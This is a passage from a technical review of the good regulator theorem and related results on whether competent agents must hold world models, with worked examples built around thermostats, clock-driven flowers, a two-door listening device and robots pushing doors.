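The result is weaker than the title suggests, since the title refers to *every* good regulator. Suppose the greenhouse has two identical small heaters, either of which supplies low heat, and the controller tosses a coin to choose between them on mild nights. The controller is still optimal, but the kind of night no longer determines its response. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and describe them as unnecessarily complex.

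Their notion of a model is also very weak. It allows a function that has the same value for every event, so if one heater setting happened to give 15 degrees every night, a controller stuck on that setting would count as a model of the weather. The proof also lets the regulator respond to the event itself, with no uncertainty about it, so a regulator could satisfy the definition by copying its input, without inferring anything.

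A low-entropy result can also be a bad one. A controller that chooses "low" on cold nights and "off" on mild ones always produces 10 degrees, and it is optimal even if the plants need 15.

Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that the theorem makes model-making compulsory and, since the brain is also a regulator, provides the basis for a "theoretical neurology". People still cite it for this purpose. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that the theorem makes internal models necessary for regulation, and objects only to using it to argue for machine consciousness.

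### Repairs to the theorem

John Wentworth repaired the theorem in 2021 in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. In his first version, the regulator receives an observation that may leave it uncertain about the system's state, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The expected utility of each response depends on the observation only through the posterior, the probability of each system state given that observation. Suppose a red sky and a north wind each make a cold night 80% likely. The regulator faces the same decision in both cases, so it responds the same way unless it varies its responses needlessly. An optimal regulator without needless variation therefore behaves as if it calculated the posterior and based its response on that alone. It need not actually calculate the posterior, since a fixed list of observations and responses would produce the same behaviour.

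Wentworth's second version gives conditions under which the regulator has to store the posterior. The regulator receives an observation and keeps a summary of it. It then receives a second input, which determines the task, and responds using only the summary and the second input. Wentworth assumes that the regulator is optimal and that it stores as little information as possible. He also assumes that the tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task requires different responses. (To simplify the proof, he takes the optimal behaviour to be unique.)

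Two observations require the same response in every task if and only if they have the same posterior. A regulator that stores as little as possible therefore gives them the same summary exactly when their posteriors match, so each summary corresponds to exactly one posterior.

This version depends on the variety of tasks. A controller that only has to set a heater may be able to treat an 80% and a 90% chance of a cold night alike, but it has to distinguish the two if someone might later ask it to bet on the weather at any odds.

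Wentworth was unsure whether his first version also held for a regulator that minimises entropy. Such a regulator can't choose its response to each observation separately. If the greenhouse is always at 15 degrees after a cold night and always at 10 after a mild one, the temperature's entropy is zero within each kind of night but one bit across all nights.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives a proof for this case and also allows chance to affect the outcome. Suppose a regulator randomises between two responses to the same observation. Its overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions it would get by always giving one response or the other. If those two distributions differ, the entropy of the mixture is higher than the weighted average of their entropies, so at least one of the fixed responses would do better. If they are the same, the randomness is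 unnecessary. A similar argument shows that a regulator without needless complexity responds the same way to observations with the same posterior.

The result concerns only the regulator's inputs and outputs, and its author stresses that it does not show the regulator's internal structure. A commenter on the proof objects that a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without modelling anything, and that the theorem does not apply to it. The regulator in the proof has no access to the outcome, whereas a thermostat responds to the temperature it controls.

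Conant and Ashby knew of this kind of regulation but thought it inferior. If a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but the blood has to cool first. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cause, and the body responds before the blood cools. Their paper concentrates on regulators that respond to causes in this way.

### Success as staying in a regulating set

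Virgo and colleagues' 2025 theorem also applies to thermostats. It takes the agent, the environment and the good set G as given. Whether the coupled agent and environment stay in G forever usually depends on their starting states.

Virgo and colleagues therefore define a *regulating set* R (unrelated to the reward R of a POMDP) as a non-empty set of joint states that lies inside G and is *forward-closed*. Forward-closed means that if the joint state is in R at one step, it is also in R at the next, so an agent and environment that start in R never leave G. The agent is a *good regulator* if at least one regulating set exists.

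The thermostat's usual cycle has two joint states, ("cold", 19) and ("warm", 20). These form a regulating set for the task of keeping the room between 19 and 25 degrees, so the thermostat is a good regulator.

This notion of success requires only that the agent would succeed from at least one starting point. The internal model principle, by contrast, assumes that the controller reaches its target from every starting point. Under the weaker requirement, a watch that runs at the correct rate is a good regulator of its own accuracy even if it is set three hours fast.

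### From a regulating set to beliefs

Once the observer has chosen a regulating set, the belief map follows from it:

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }.

An observer who uses this map describes an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. The observer attributes to the agent a model that matches the true environment, and the attributed beliefs specify which states are possible without assigning them probabilities.

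For these beliefs, Virgo and colleagues state the consistency condition as

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)) for every x and s.

The new belief must include every environment state that the old belief and the new evidence leave possible. It may also include other states, so the agent may forget information.

A second regulating set for the thermostat illustrates forgetting. This set pairs "cold" with every whole-number temperature from 19 to 24, and "warm" with every one from 20 to 25. In the state "warm", the thermostat turns the heater off, so the room must next be between 19 and 24 degrees. If the sensor then reads "cold", which it does only below 20, the room must be at exactly 19. But the map assigns the state "cold" the whole range from 19 to 24. The new belief is correct but vaguer than the evidence warrants. Virgo and colleagues compare this to a person who forgets details no longer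 needed for a task.

The main lemma in the proof is that R is forward-closed if and only if ψ is consistent. Suppose R is forward-closed, and take any joint state (x, y) in R, so that y is in ψ(x). The next joint state is (u(x, s), y′), where s is the sensor value and y′ is the environment's next state. This state is also in R, so y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). The set update(ψ(x), r(x), s) consists of exactly the states y′ that arise in this way from some y in ψ(x) with sensor value s, so all of them are in the new belief ψ(u(x, s)), as consistency requires. The same steps in reverse show that if ψ is consistent, R is forward-closed.

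### From the good set to a goal

The observer turns the good set into a goal in a similar way, using the *normative map*:

φ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in G }.

When the agent is in state x, its goal is met if the environment's state is in φ(x). If φ(x) is empty, the agent never wants to be in x. The map φ does not have to satisfy a consistency condition.

Virgo and colleagues call an agent a *subjective good regulator* if it succeeds by the standard of its own attributed beliefs and goal. This requires three things, each of which corresponds to a property of the regulating set:

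| Property of R | What the observer attributes to the agent |
|---|---|
| R is forward-closed | It updates its beliefs consistently |
| R lies inside G | It believes in every state that its goal is met: ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) |
| R is not empty | In at least one state, its belief allows some state of the world |

The first row is the lemma, and the other two follow directly from the definitions. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can describe it as a subjective good regulator with the same environment as its attributed model. The third row is needed because an agent whose beliefs contain no possible worlds would satisfy the second row automatically.

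The proof assumes that both machines are deterministic, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend the proof to probabilistic systems. It does not require the agent to be optimal or simple, or to be able to fully observe its environment.

If the agent and environment start in R, the attributed beliefs are true at every step, because the joint state never leaves R. But the proof also works for an environment that the observer only imagines, and then some of the beliefs may be false. For example, the observer might imagine an ordinary room for a thermostat that actually has a lamp next to its sensor.

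Even when the good set concerns only the agent's own state, the regulating set pairs each state of the agent with states of its surroundings. Suppose a lizard basks whenever it cools down, and this keeps it healthy only in places with enough sun. An observer can then say that the lizard believes it is somewhere with enough sun. Virgo and colleagues conclude informally that every system that regulates itself well must have a model of its environment.

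### A flower with a clock and no sensor

Some flowers open and close by an internal daily clock. Flowers of the iris family are open during the day, and those of the cactus family are open at night (*Pressure Actuated Cellular Structures*, 2019).

Imagine a flower that has only a clock. Its two internal states, "open" and "closed", alternate at every step, and the world alternates between day and night. The flower senses nothing, and its movements do not affect the sun. The four joint states form two separate cycles:

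- In phase: (open, day), then (closed, night), then (open, day) again.
- Out of phase: (open, night), then (closed, day), then (open, night) again.

Suppose the observer says that the flower should be open by day and closed by night. The good set consists of the two in-phase states and is also the only regulating set. The belief map assigns {day} to "open" and {night} to "closed". Under this attribution, the flower believes that it is day when it opens, and it wants to be open by day.

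Another observer says that the same flower should be open by night and closed by day. The out-of-phase states are then both the good set and the regulating set. On this description, the flower believes that it is night when it opens, and it wants to be open by night. The flower's clock gives no reason to prefer either description.

The observers can't combine their beliefs and goals freely:

| When open, the flower believes | It wants to be open by day | It wants to be open by night |
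|---|---|---|
| It is day | Succeeds in its own view | Fails in its own view |
| It is night | Fails in its own view | Succeeds in its own view |

A less demanding goal can require the same beliefs. Suppose the flower must be open by day but may be open or closed at night. Being open then meets the goal at any hour, but the observer must still attribute to the open flower the belief that it is day. If the flower is open at night, it will be closed at the next step, when day comes, and will fail.

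### What the starting phase settles

If the flower happens to start open by day, it stays in phase forever. All its beliefs are then true under the in-phase description, and it achieves its goal. Under the out-of-phase description, all its beliefs are false and it never achieves its goal, although it always believes it has. Because it receives no evidence, it cannot discover the mistake.

The starting phase therefore determines which description makes the flower actually successful. For it to determine the flower's beliefs too, the observer must add a rule, such as choosing the description under which those beliefs are true. Dennett's first rule for beliefs has a similar effect, since an observer who follows it attributes true beliefs unless there is reason to suppose an error.

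Applying such a rule afresh at every moment leads to an odd result. Suppose someone flies the flower to the other side of the world, where day and night are reversed, and its clock keeps running as before. An observer who always requires true beliefs has to say that the flight changed the flower's goal from being open by day to being open by night. An observer who keeps the original description says that the flower still wants to be open by day but is now wrong about the time. The theorem permits both descriptions, but the second seems better because the flight changed nothing inside the flower.

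### How definite the beliefs can be

Most agents have more than one regulating set for the same goal. The union of any collection of regulating sets is also a regulating set. If a joint state is in the union, it is in one of the original sets, so the next joint state is in that set and therefore in the union. The union is non-empty and lies inside G. The union of all the regulating sets is thus the largest one.

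If the agent succeeds from some starting state, the path from that state never leaves G and so is itself a regulating set. The largest regulating set contains exactly the joint states from which the agent would succeed forever. The beliefs corresponding to this largest set are the least committed available. When the agent is in state x, it believes only that the environment is in a state where the agent's future behaviour will work.

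For a sharper belief, the observer can start from a single joint state in the largest set and include only the states on the path from it. Every regulating set that contains the starting state also contains this path and lies inside the largest set, so its beliefs fall between these two extremes. For the thermostat, with temperatures in whole degrees, three of the possible choices are:

| Regulating set | Belief in state "cold" | Belief in state "warm" |
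|---|---|---|
| Path from ("cold", 19) | 19° | 20° |
| Path from ("cold", 21) | 19° or 21° | 20°, 21° or 22° |
| Largest set | 19° to 24° | 20° to 25° |

The first choice always attributes knowledge of the exact temperature to the thermostat, although its sensor distinguishes only "cold" from "warm". The extra precision comes from the observer's assumption about the initial state of the thermostat and the room.

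Sharper beliefs can also include useless knowledge. Suppose the flower's environment also records whether it rained on the day someone sowed the seed. This fact never changes and affects neither the flower nor the daylight. If the task is for the flower to be open by day, the largest regulating set includes both versions of the past. An open flower then believes that it is day and has no belief about the rain.

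A path that starts with rain contains only states with rain. An observer who uses this path must say that the open flower believes it is day and that it rained when its seed was sown. This belief is consistent, because a fact that never changes requires no updating. But the flower has never had any evidence of the rain, and the observer would attribute the opposite belief to an identical flower sown on a dry day. The observer could even attribute the wrong belief about the rain, and nothing that happened to the flower would ever contradict it.

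Baltieri and colleagues have a related notion, the *trivial model*. Such a model describes a system of two parts that do not affect each other, but follows only one of them, so it gives no information about the other. The rain and the flower's daily cycle are two such parts.

The flower and the daylight do not affect each other either. Whether they are in phase is fixed at the start, as the rain is, and the flower has no evidence about it. But the flower's success depends on the phase and not on the rain, so the largest regulating set for being open by day includes the belief about the phase but not the one about the rain.

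This makes the largest set attractive, but it can leave out useful information. In normal use, a thermostat enters the state "cold" only after a reading below 20 degrees. The largest set still allows temperatures up to 24 in that state, because a thermostat that started in "cold" in a room at 24 degrees would also succeed. The set therefore omits information that the state carries when the thermostat has entered it through its sensor.

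### Doorstops, detectives and simple robots

Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how little the theorem may require of an agent. They treat it as having one internal state, one action and one sensor value. Its environment may be complicated, including the door, the wind and everyone who passes through. If the door would stay open under some conditions, the doorstop is a good regulator, and an observer can attribute beliefs to it.

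The doorstop has only one internal state, so it can have only one belief, that its surroundings are in R. If they are in R now, they will be in R at the next step, so the doorstop can consistently keep this belief forever. The attributed model may include the whole mechanics of doors and wind, but the belief never depends on what the doorstop does or what happens to it. Virgo and colleagues see no need to take this interpretation seriously.

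At the other extreme, they mention a detective who gathers clues and eliminates suspects. Suppose the culprit is Ann, Bob or Carol, and a guilty person's alibi always fails when the detective checks it. The detective checks Ann's alibi and accuses her if it fails. If it holds, the detective checks Bob's and accuses him if it fails. If Bob's also holds, the detective accuses Carol. The good set excludes every joint state in which the detective has accused an innocent person.

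In the largest regulating set, the detective starts with the belief {Ann, Bob, Carol} and has the belief {Bob, Carol} after clearing Ann. The set excludes Ann at this point because, if she were guilty, the detective would later accuse someone else. Each accusation comes with the belief that the accused is the culprit. These are the beliefs we would expect, and they change with the evidence.

The sharper beliefs are much less convincing here. If Carol is guilty, the path from the actual start contains only states in which she is guilty. An observer who uses this path must say that the detective knew the answer before checking any alibis, which would make the investigation pointless.

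Many simple robots fall between the doorstop and the detective. Virgo and colleagues cite work by Valentino Braitenberg and Randall Beer on agents that perform tasks with no apparent internal model. One of Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles has two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle veers left, towards the light.

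Suppose the vehicle's task is to keep approaching the lamp, and its internal state records which sensor receives more light. When the left sensor receives more, an observer might describe the vehicle as believing that the lamp is to the left, that the ground is firm enough for its wheels and that no wall is in the way. Only the belief about the lamp's direction changes with the vehicle's internal state. The other two stay the same, like the doorstop's belief, and describe conditions the vehicle relies on.

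For this reason, the theorem does not conflict with the claim that such robots work without a model. That claim usually means that the robot has no internal component that represents its surroundings in detail. The theorem allows beliefs to be attributed to the robot's whole state without requiring such a component. Virgo and colleagues suggest that models and the physical coupling between an agent and its surroundings are "two sides of the same coin".

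### The complaint that the theorem is too cheap

A notion of belief that applies to doorstops may seem too permissive to be interesting. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) makes this complaint about Conant and Ashby's theorem and the internal model principle. He argues that both define "internal model" so broadly that the term covers systems that do not use one, so neither is evidence that a successful agent needs an internal model of the world.

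His paper predates the 2025 theorem, but the complaint seems to apply even more strongly to the theorem. The proof mostly restates the definition of a regulating set in terms of beliefs, so if we already know that an agent can succeed, we learn nothing more by learning that it has beliefs in this sense.

Virgo and colleagues reply that any theorem of the form "every good regulator has a model" must apply to a doorstop as well as a detective. Their theorem does this by allowing models to be more or less trivial. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model. They suggest that an agent's model is less trivial when the agent is more closely intertwined with its environment, but they do not define a measure of this and say much remains to be worked out.

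The reply answers the objection that doorstops are counterexamples. Giving this reply also means conceding most of Thobani's point, because success alone then doesn't show that anything inside the agent functions as a model. To show that, a researcher would have to examine how the attributed beliefs vary with the agent's state and respond to its inputs.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) proposes a test that compares a system's output with and without a regulator. It measures the complexity of the output by the length of its shortest description. If the regulator makes the output simpler, the paper treats this as evidence that the regulator shares information with the system and probably uses a model of it. The test is quantitative and does not rely on probabilities, but it may not exclude the doorstop, because a record of a door banging in the wind is much more complex than a record of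 a door that stays open.

However, the 2025 theorem rules out some attributions. If the flower's clock breaks and the flower stays open permanently, it has no regulating set for the task of being open by day and closed by night, because it fails every night. No observer can describe it as updating its beliefs consistently in this environment while always believing that it is achieving that goal. The "doom environment" of McGregor and colleagues, in which success is impossible, fits both the broken flower and the working one. Virgo and colleagues can distinguish the two because they require the attributed model to be the environment in which the agent has its task.

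## How little an agent needs to believe to perform its tasks

For a task defined by a good set, the largest regulating set gives the least committed beliefs that an observer can attribute to a successful agent. This result covers one task at a time in a deterministic environment. For tasks with chance and rewards, an observer can ask how much the agent has to remember. An agent cannot respond differently to two histories that leave it in the same internal state, so histories that require different behaviour must leave it in different states.

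How much an agent needs to remember depends on what it uses its memory for. It may need only enough to choose its present action, or enough to keep choosing well as new signals arrive. Predicting every later observation usually requires remembering even more.

### Three actions and five counts

The two-door device can take three actions before it stops, so a label with three values is enough to specify its current action. Suppose an engineer tries to save memory by storing only that label, so that the counts −1, 0 and 1 all become "listen". If the next signal is "left", a device that was at count 1 should open the left door and a device that was at count 0 should listen again, but the merged state cannot lead to both actions.

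The machine must therefore keep counts 0 and 1 separate, even though they produce the same action. A "right" signal separates 0 from −1 in the same way, and either signal separates 1 from −1. Counts 2 and −2 produce different actions from each other and from the other three counts. So any machine that follows this policy needs at least five internal states before it stops, plus one for having stopped.

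The device can still forget the order of the signals and how many it has heard, because only their difference affects what it does.

Prediction takes more memory. If each signal is correct with probability 0.85, the next signal is "left" with probability 0.745 at count 1 and 0.829 at count 2. If the device kept listening, this probability would be 0.846 at count 3 and would approach 0.85 at higher counts without reaching it. An agent that must give the exact probability of the next signal, however long it listens, needs infinitely many states, because it needs a different one for every difference between the two totals.

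### Information states

An *information state* is a summary of the history that keeps what matters for reward. In *Approximate Information State* (2022), Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues define it by two conditions. Let h be the history, z the summary of h, a an action and z′ the summary after the next step. For every history and every action,

E[reward | h, a] = E[reward | z, a] and P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a).

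The summary must predict the next reward and its own next value as accurately as the whole history does. It does not have to predict the observations.

A summary z that meets the two conditions is enough for optimal action. In a task with a fixed last step, only the immediate reward matters on that step, and by the first condition it depends on the history only through z. The best action and its value are therefore functions of z. On the step before, the value of an action is its expected reward plus the expected value of the next summary. By the two conditions, both depend on the history only through z, so the best action does too. The same argument applies to each earlier step, and discounting extends it to tasks with no last step.

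The probabilistic belief in a POMDP always meets both conditions, but a smaller summary often does too. In the two-door task, the difference between the totals is an information state. It determines the probability that each door is the right one, and so the expected reward for opening it. It also determines the probability that the next signal will raise or lower the difference.

The device's five counts do not quite meet the definition, because its conditions cover every action, including ones the agent would never take. If the agent listened at count 2, a "left" signal would raise the difference to 3, which is outside the five counts. The device needs only five because it never listens at count 2. Working out the best policy can therefore take more distinctions than carrying it out, since it also requires evaluating a third signal.

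### Summaries that are nearly good enough

Exact conditions exclude most real agents, as they did for belief maps. Subramanian and colleagues therefore also define an approximate information state and limit the reward it can cost. Suppose that predictions of the next reward from the summary are never wrong by more than α, and that predictions of the next summary are never wrong by more than β in the probability they give to any event. Let κ be the difference between the highest and lowest values that the agent's simplified model assigns to its situations. An agent that acts optimally according to that model then loses at most

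2(α + γκβ) / (1 − γ)

in expected total reward, compared with the best policy that uses the whole history.

The bound comes from following an error through the Bellman equation. On one step, the value the agent computes can be wrong by up to α because of the reward and γκβ because of the prediction, plus γ times the error in the next value. If e is the largest total error, then e ≤ α + γκβ + γe, so e ≤ (α + γκβ)/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overrate its own policy by e and underrate the best one by e.

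With α = 0.01, β = 0.001 and κ = 10, the loss is at most 0.38 if γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.99, the same errors raise the limit to 3.98, which is large when all values lie within a range of 10. An agent that gives more weight to the distant future therefore needs a much more accurate summary for the same guarantee.

The guarantee can also be far too pessimistic, because α and β are the largest errors over all possible histories. Suppose loud signals are right 86% of the time and quiet ones 84%. The two-door device counts them all alike, which hardly ever matters. But if ten loud "left" signals alternate with ten quiet "right" signals, the count is 0, while the probability that the food is on the left is 0.83. If loud and quiet signals are equally common, the probability of that pattern of volumes alone is less than one in a million. Longer patterns of this kind produce even larger errors, so the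 worst case gives no useful limit for a device that almost always does well.

### What coarser summaries lose

Computer scientists have several other ways to simplify a description of an environment. *Bisimulation* merges two states if every action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading to each merged group. If the states are whole histories, these are the two conditions for an information state. A *value-equivalent* model can predict the wrong events as long as it gives the right values for the policies under consideration. Even coarser abstractions preserve only the best action.

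A more elaborate two-door task separates them. Before the first signal, a lamp shows the device the colour of the back wall, which never appears again and affects nothing. The signals alternate between a high and a low voice, which doesn't affect their accuracy. The device also learns whether the prize is a plate worth 40 or a sealed box that is equally likely to be worth 80 or nothing. After opening the right door, it sees what it has won and collects it on the next step. The wrong door is worth nothing, each signal reduces the payoff by 1, and discounting is negligible.

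| What the summary preserves | What it has to keep | Where it fails although the one above succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The full Bayesian belief | Wall colour, next voice, plate or box, difference | – |
| Predictions of every observation | Next voice, plate or box, difference | Naming the colour of the wall |
| Rewards and its own next value (bisimulation) | Plate or box, difference | Predicting the next voice |
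| The value of every action | Difference | Choosing well if the device may swap its prize |
| The device's policy | Difference, up to 2 either way | Waiting for a larger lead if the stakes rise |
| The best present action | "Listen", "left" or "right" | Choosing the action after this one |

The plate and the box have the same expected value, so a model in which every prize is a plate worth 40 gives the right value for every action, and a lead of two is best in either case. Now suppose the device may exchange whatever it finds for something worth 50. The plate then leads to a prize worth 50, while the box leads to 80 half the time and 50 otherwise, or 65 on average. With signals that are 85% reliable, a lead of two is still best for 50, but a lead of three is best for 65. A device that has kept the plate and the box separate can still choose correctly because it represents what each might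 lead to, but one that has merged them cannot.

The ordering in the table holds only if the device can see its rewards or predict them from what it sees. If rewards depend on something that never affects the observations, an agent could predict every observation perfectly and still not know which action to take.

### How a goal creates distinctions

In the table, someone chose the environment's states first and then removed the ones that did not matter. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) instead starts with a goal and derives the states from it. It defines a goal as a preference among probability distributions over "experiences", which are sequences of actions and observations. If the agent is indifferent between two distributions, they belong to the same *telic state*. The idea comes from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held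 that people group different objects together as cups because each can be used for drinking, not because they share a nature.

Suppose someone wants to walk to the park and does not care how. All routes that get there are then equivalent and belong to one state. If the walker also wants coffee, and only some routes pass a favourite café, the state splits in two. This split comes entirely from the new goal, since the streets have not changed.

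This gives a precise account of one way that goals constrain beliefs. If observers think the walker only wants to reach the park, they have no reason to attribute a belief about the café to the walker, but they do if they think the walker also wants coffee. Amir and colleagues go further and propose that an agent's description of its world and its evaluation of that world arise together from its goal. But they assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, which it can use to predict the experiences each policy will produce. The goal then determines which of the model's distinctions the agent can ignore, but it doesn't supply the model, so the walker still has to know which streets pass the café.

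### Simulating a world and predicting it

A minimal world model can also be the simplest simulation that is suitable for testing any agent, which is quite different from the least an agent must remember. In *AI in a vat* (2025), Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri consider researchers who want to test an AI system in a simulated world before they release it, but who may need to simplify the simulation because an accurate one could take too much computation. Since they do not know in advance what the system will do or want, they can discard only details that no agent could detect through its actions and observations, even if other details are irrelevant to a particular policy or reward. They could remove the colour of the wall behind the doors if they also removed the lamp, but they would have to keep the voices.

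Predicting signals can take much more memory than simulating them. A program can simulate the original two-door signals with two hidden states, because it only has to pick a side for the food and then produce signals that favour that side. To predict those signals, an observer who cannot see the hidden state needs a separate belief for every difference between the totals. Baltieri and Virgo mention that researchers in computational mechanics, which studies the structure of optimal prediction, call such beliefs mixed states.

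Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri find a trade-off between a world model's efficiency and how easily people can interpret it, and conclude that no single model is best for every purpose. They give separate procedures for minimizing memory use, identifying the limits of what an agent could learn, and tracing the causes of a bad outcome. The number of states in a minimal model of an environment therefore does not measure what an agent in that environment must believe.

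### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent can perform a single task without remembering much, and an observer can explain its policy for that task with different combinations of beliefs and goals. An agent that can carry out many different instructions needs to know more. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if such an agent is competent enough, an observer can use the agent's choices to recover the probabilities that govern its environment.

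The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state. For each state s, action a and next state s′, there is a fixed probability P that a leads from s to s′. The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, so it can recover from any mistake.

A basic goal is a set of states and actions that the agent must reach now, on the next step, or at some later time. A sequence of n basic goals, which the agent must complete in order, has *depth* n. The agent may also receive several sequences and succeed by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

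The agent's policy is deterministic and takes the goal as an additional input. Its *failure rate* δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could achieve. If the highest achievable probability is 0.6 and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.54. This condition concerns the agent's performance and does not involve its design, training or reasoning.

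### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.3 on each push. An observer gives it a goal with two options. The robot can either wave or nod, and then it must push the door ten times. If it waved, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it nodded, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. Waving and nodding are just two of its actions, and whichever it does first commits it to that option. The robot can always return to the closed door and try again, so after it commits, its chance of success depends only on the door.

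| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | nod |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | nod |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | nod |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | wave |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | wave |

An optimal robot switches from nodding to waving at k = 3. From this, the observer can conclude that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, without watching any pushes. More pushes would narrow the range.

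A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 has more freedom. It may choose the less likely option whenever that option is at least half as likely as the other, which is true when k is 2 or 3. It might therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4. This makes its choices less informative, but it still can't switch earlier or later without breaking the condition.

Richens and colleagues repeat the procedure for every transition and prove that each estimate P̂ satisfies

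|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | No failures beyond the unavoidable | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.224 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because for each push the robot must first reach the door and push it, and then get a particular result. The first row corresponds to 50 attempts. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have accurate probabilities built into its choices, if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals.

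Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 can be wrong about it by up to 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. Such an agent may behave as if the event never happens. Richens and colleagues say this fits the intuition that agents with limited skill or short horizons need only model the more common transitions.

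The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only the either-or goals about repeated attempts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses even simpler goals, each a choice between only two sequences. For example, the robot might have to either wave and then get the door open once, or nod and then find it stuck s times in a row. If each attempt opens the door with probability 0.3, three failures in a row have probability 0.34 and four have probability 0.24, so an optimal robot nods when s is 3 and waves when s is 4. These two choices alone place the door's probability of opening between 0.28 and 0.32. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

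### A test with a partly competent agent

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent had learned about the environment from random movement lasting 500 to 10,000 steps. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

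For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and greater depths did not reduce it further. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. A likely reason is that deep goals reveal an agent's estimates very precisely, so the remaining error is in the estimates themselves, and the procedure cannot recover facts the agent never learned.

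All the agents failed completely at some of the goals, so none met the theorem's condition at any useful failure rate. The procedure still worked well when the average failure rate was low, which suggests that the theorem's requirement of competence at every goal is stronger than necessary. But each agent planned its behaviour with an explicit model of the environment, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment tests whether an observer can extract a model that is known to be there, and leaves open whether an agent trained without one would develop it.

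### Why immediate goals require so little

A second theorem in the same paper shows that when all of an agent's goals have to be met on the next step, its choices place no limit on any single transition probability, even if the agent is optimal.

Suppose the robot can push or kick the door, and it pushes whenever someone asks for the door to be open on the next step. If this choice is optimal, pushing must work at least as often as kicking. But both might work 1% of the time, or both 99%, and pushing would still be optimal. The robot's choices therefore rule out some combinations of probabilities, but each probability on its own could still be anything from 0 to 1. To succeed at immediate goals, an agent only has to know which action is best. It never has to compare an action's chance of success with the chance of a different outcome over many attempts.

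The two-door device has a more demanding task, and an observer can use its policy to narrow down the possible values of q, but only if the observer knows the stakes. The general-agents theorem does not use stakes, because the agent has to maximise the probability of an event the observer specifies.

### Agents that randomise and agents that cannot see

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent cannot see the whole state, and replies soon followed. Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot can achieve at least half the best possible success rate, whatever the door's probability, by tossing a fair coin to choose between waving and nodding and then carrying out that option perfectly. The robot is equally likely to wave or nod first whatever k is, so its first action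 reveals nothing about the door's probability.

Randomising below that limit makes the agent's beliefs harder to infer from its choices. For 50 attempts at a transition with probability 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the guaranteed error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12. The agent still needs the information, because it must usually choose the better of two options when they differ enough.

More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when states are hidden, even if every state looks alike to the agent. The proof depends on the goals having no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually visit the right state and take the right action there as often as necessary, so it only has to pick the more likely option with its first action and does not need to see anything after that.

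An agent in such a world could achieve a goal without knowing it had done so. It also could never have learned the probabilities from experience if all its observations had been the same. The theorem shows that if an agent reliably made the right first choice for all these goals, the probabilities could be worked out from its choices. It does not explain how an agent could become that competent. Cifuentes suggests that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking a long time. He also notes that if goals concerned observations instead of hidden states, an agent that could see nothing would not need to know anything about the underlying world. Goals about observations seem closer to most tasks an agent could learn.

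Classical results on POMDPs show that an agent *can* act optimally by tracking beliefs, but not that it has to. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) starts from this gap, which is the same as the one between an information state and a belief. Nayebi assumes good average performance over a chosen collection of tasks instead of competence at every goal, and allows the agent to randomise.

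He treats each task as a bet between two outcomes. If one outcome has a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.25, an agent that chooses the worse bet 3% of the time succeeds with probability 0.735, which is 2% below the best possible 0.75. Conversely, an agent that falls short by no more than 2% can choose the worse bet at most 3% of the time. When the outcomes are nearly equally likely, a wrong choice barely lowers the chance of success, so good performance is weak evidence about what the agent can distinguish.

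In environments with hidden states, the bets concern future observations, and an agent that does well on average must have a memory that distinguishes histories for which the better bet clearly differs. In the two-door device, "left" is the better bet for the next signal at both count 1 and count 2, so that bet doesn't require the agent to tell the counts apart. But the better bet on whether at least nine of the next ten signals will be "left" changes between the counts, because the probability is 0.46 at count 1 and 0.53 at count 2. An agent that merged the two counts would sometimes bet wrongly, though it would lose only about 10 to 14% of its success rate when it did.

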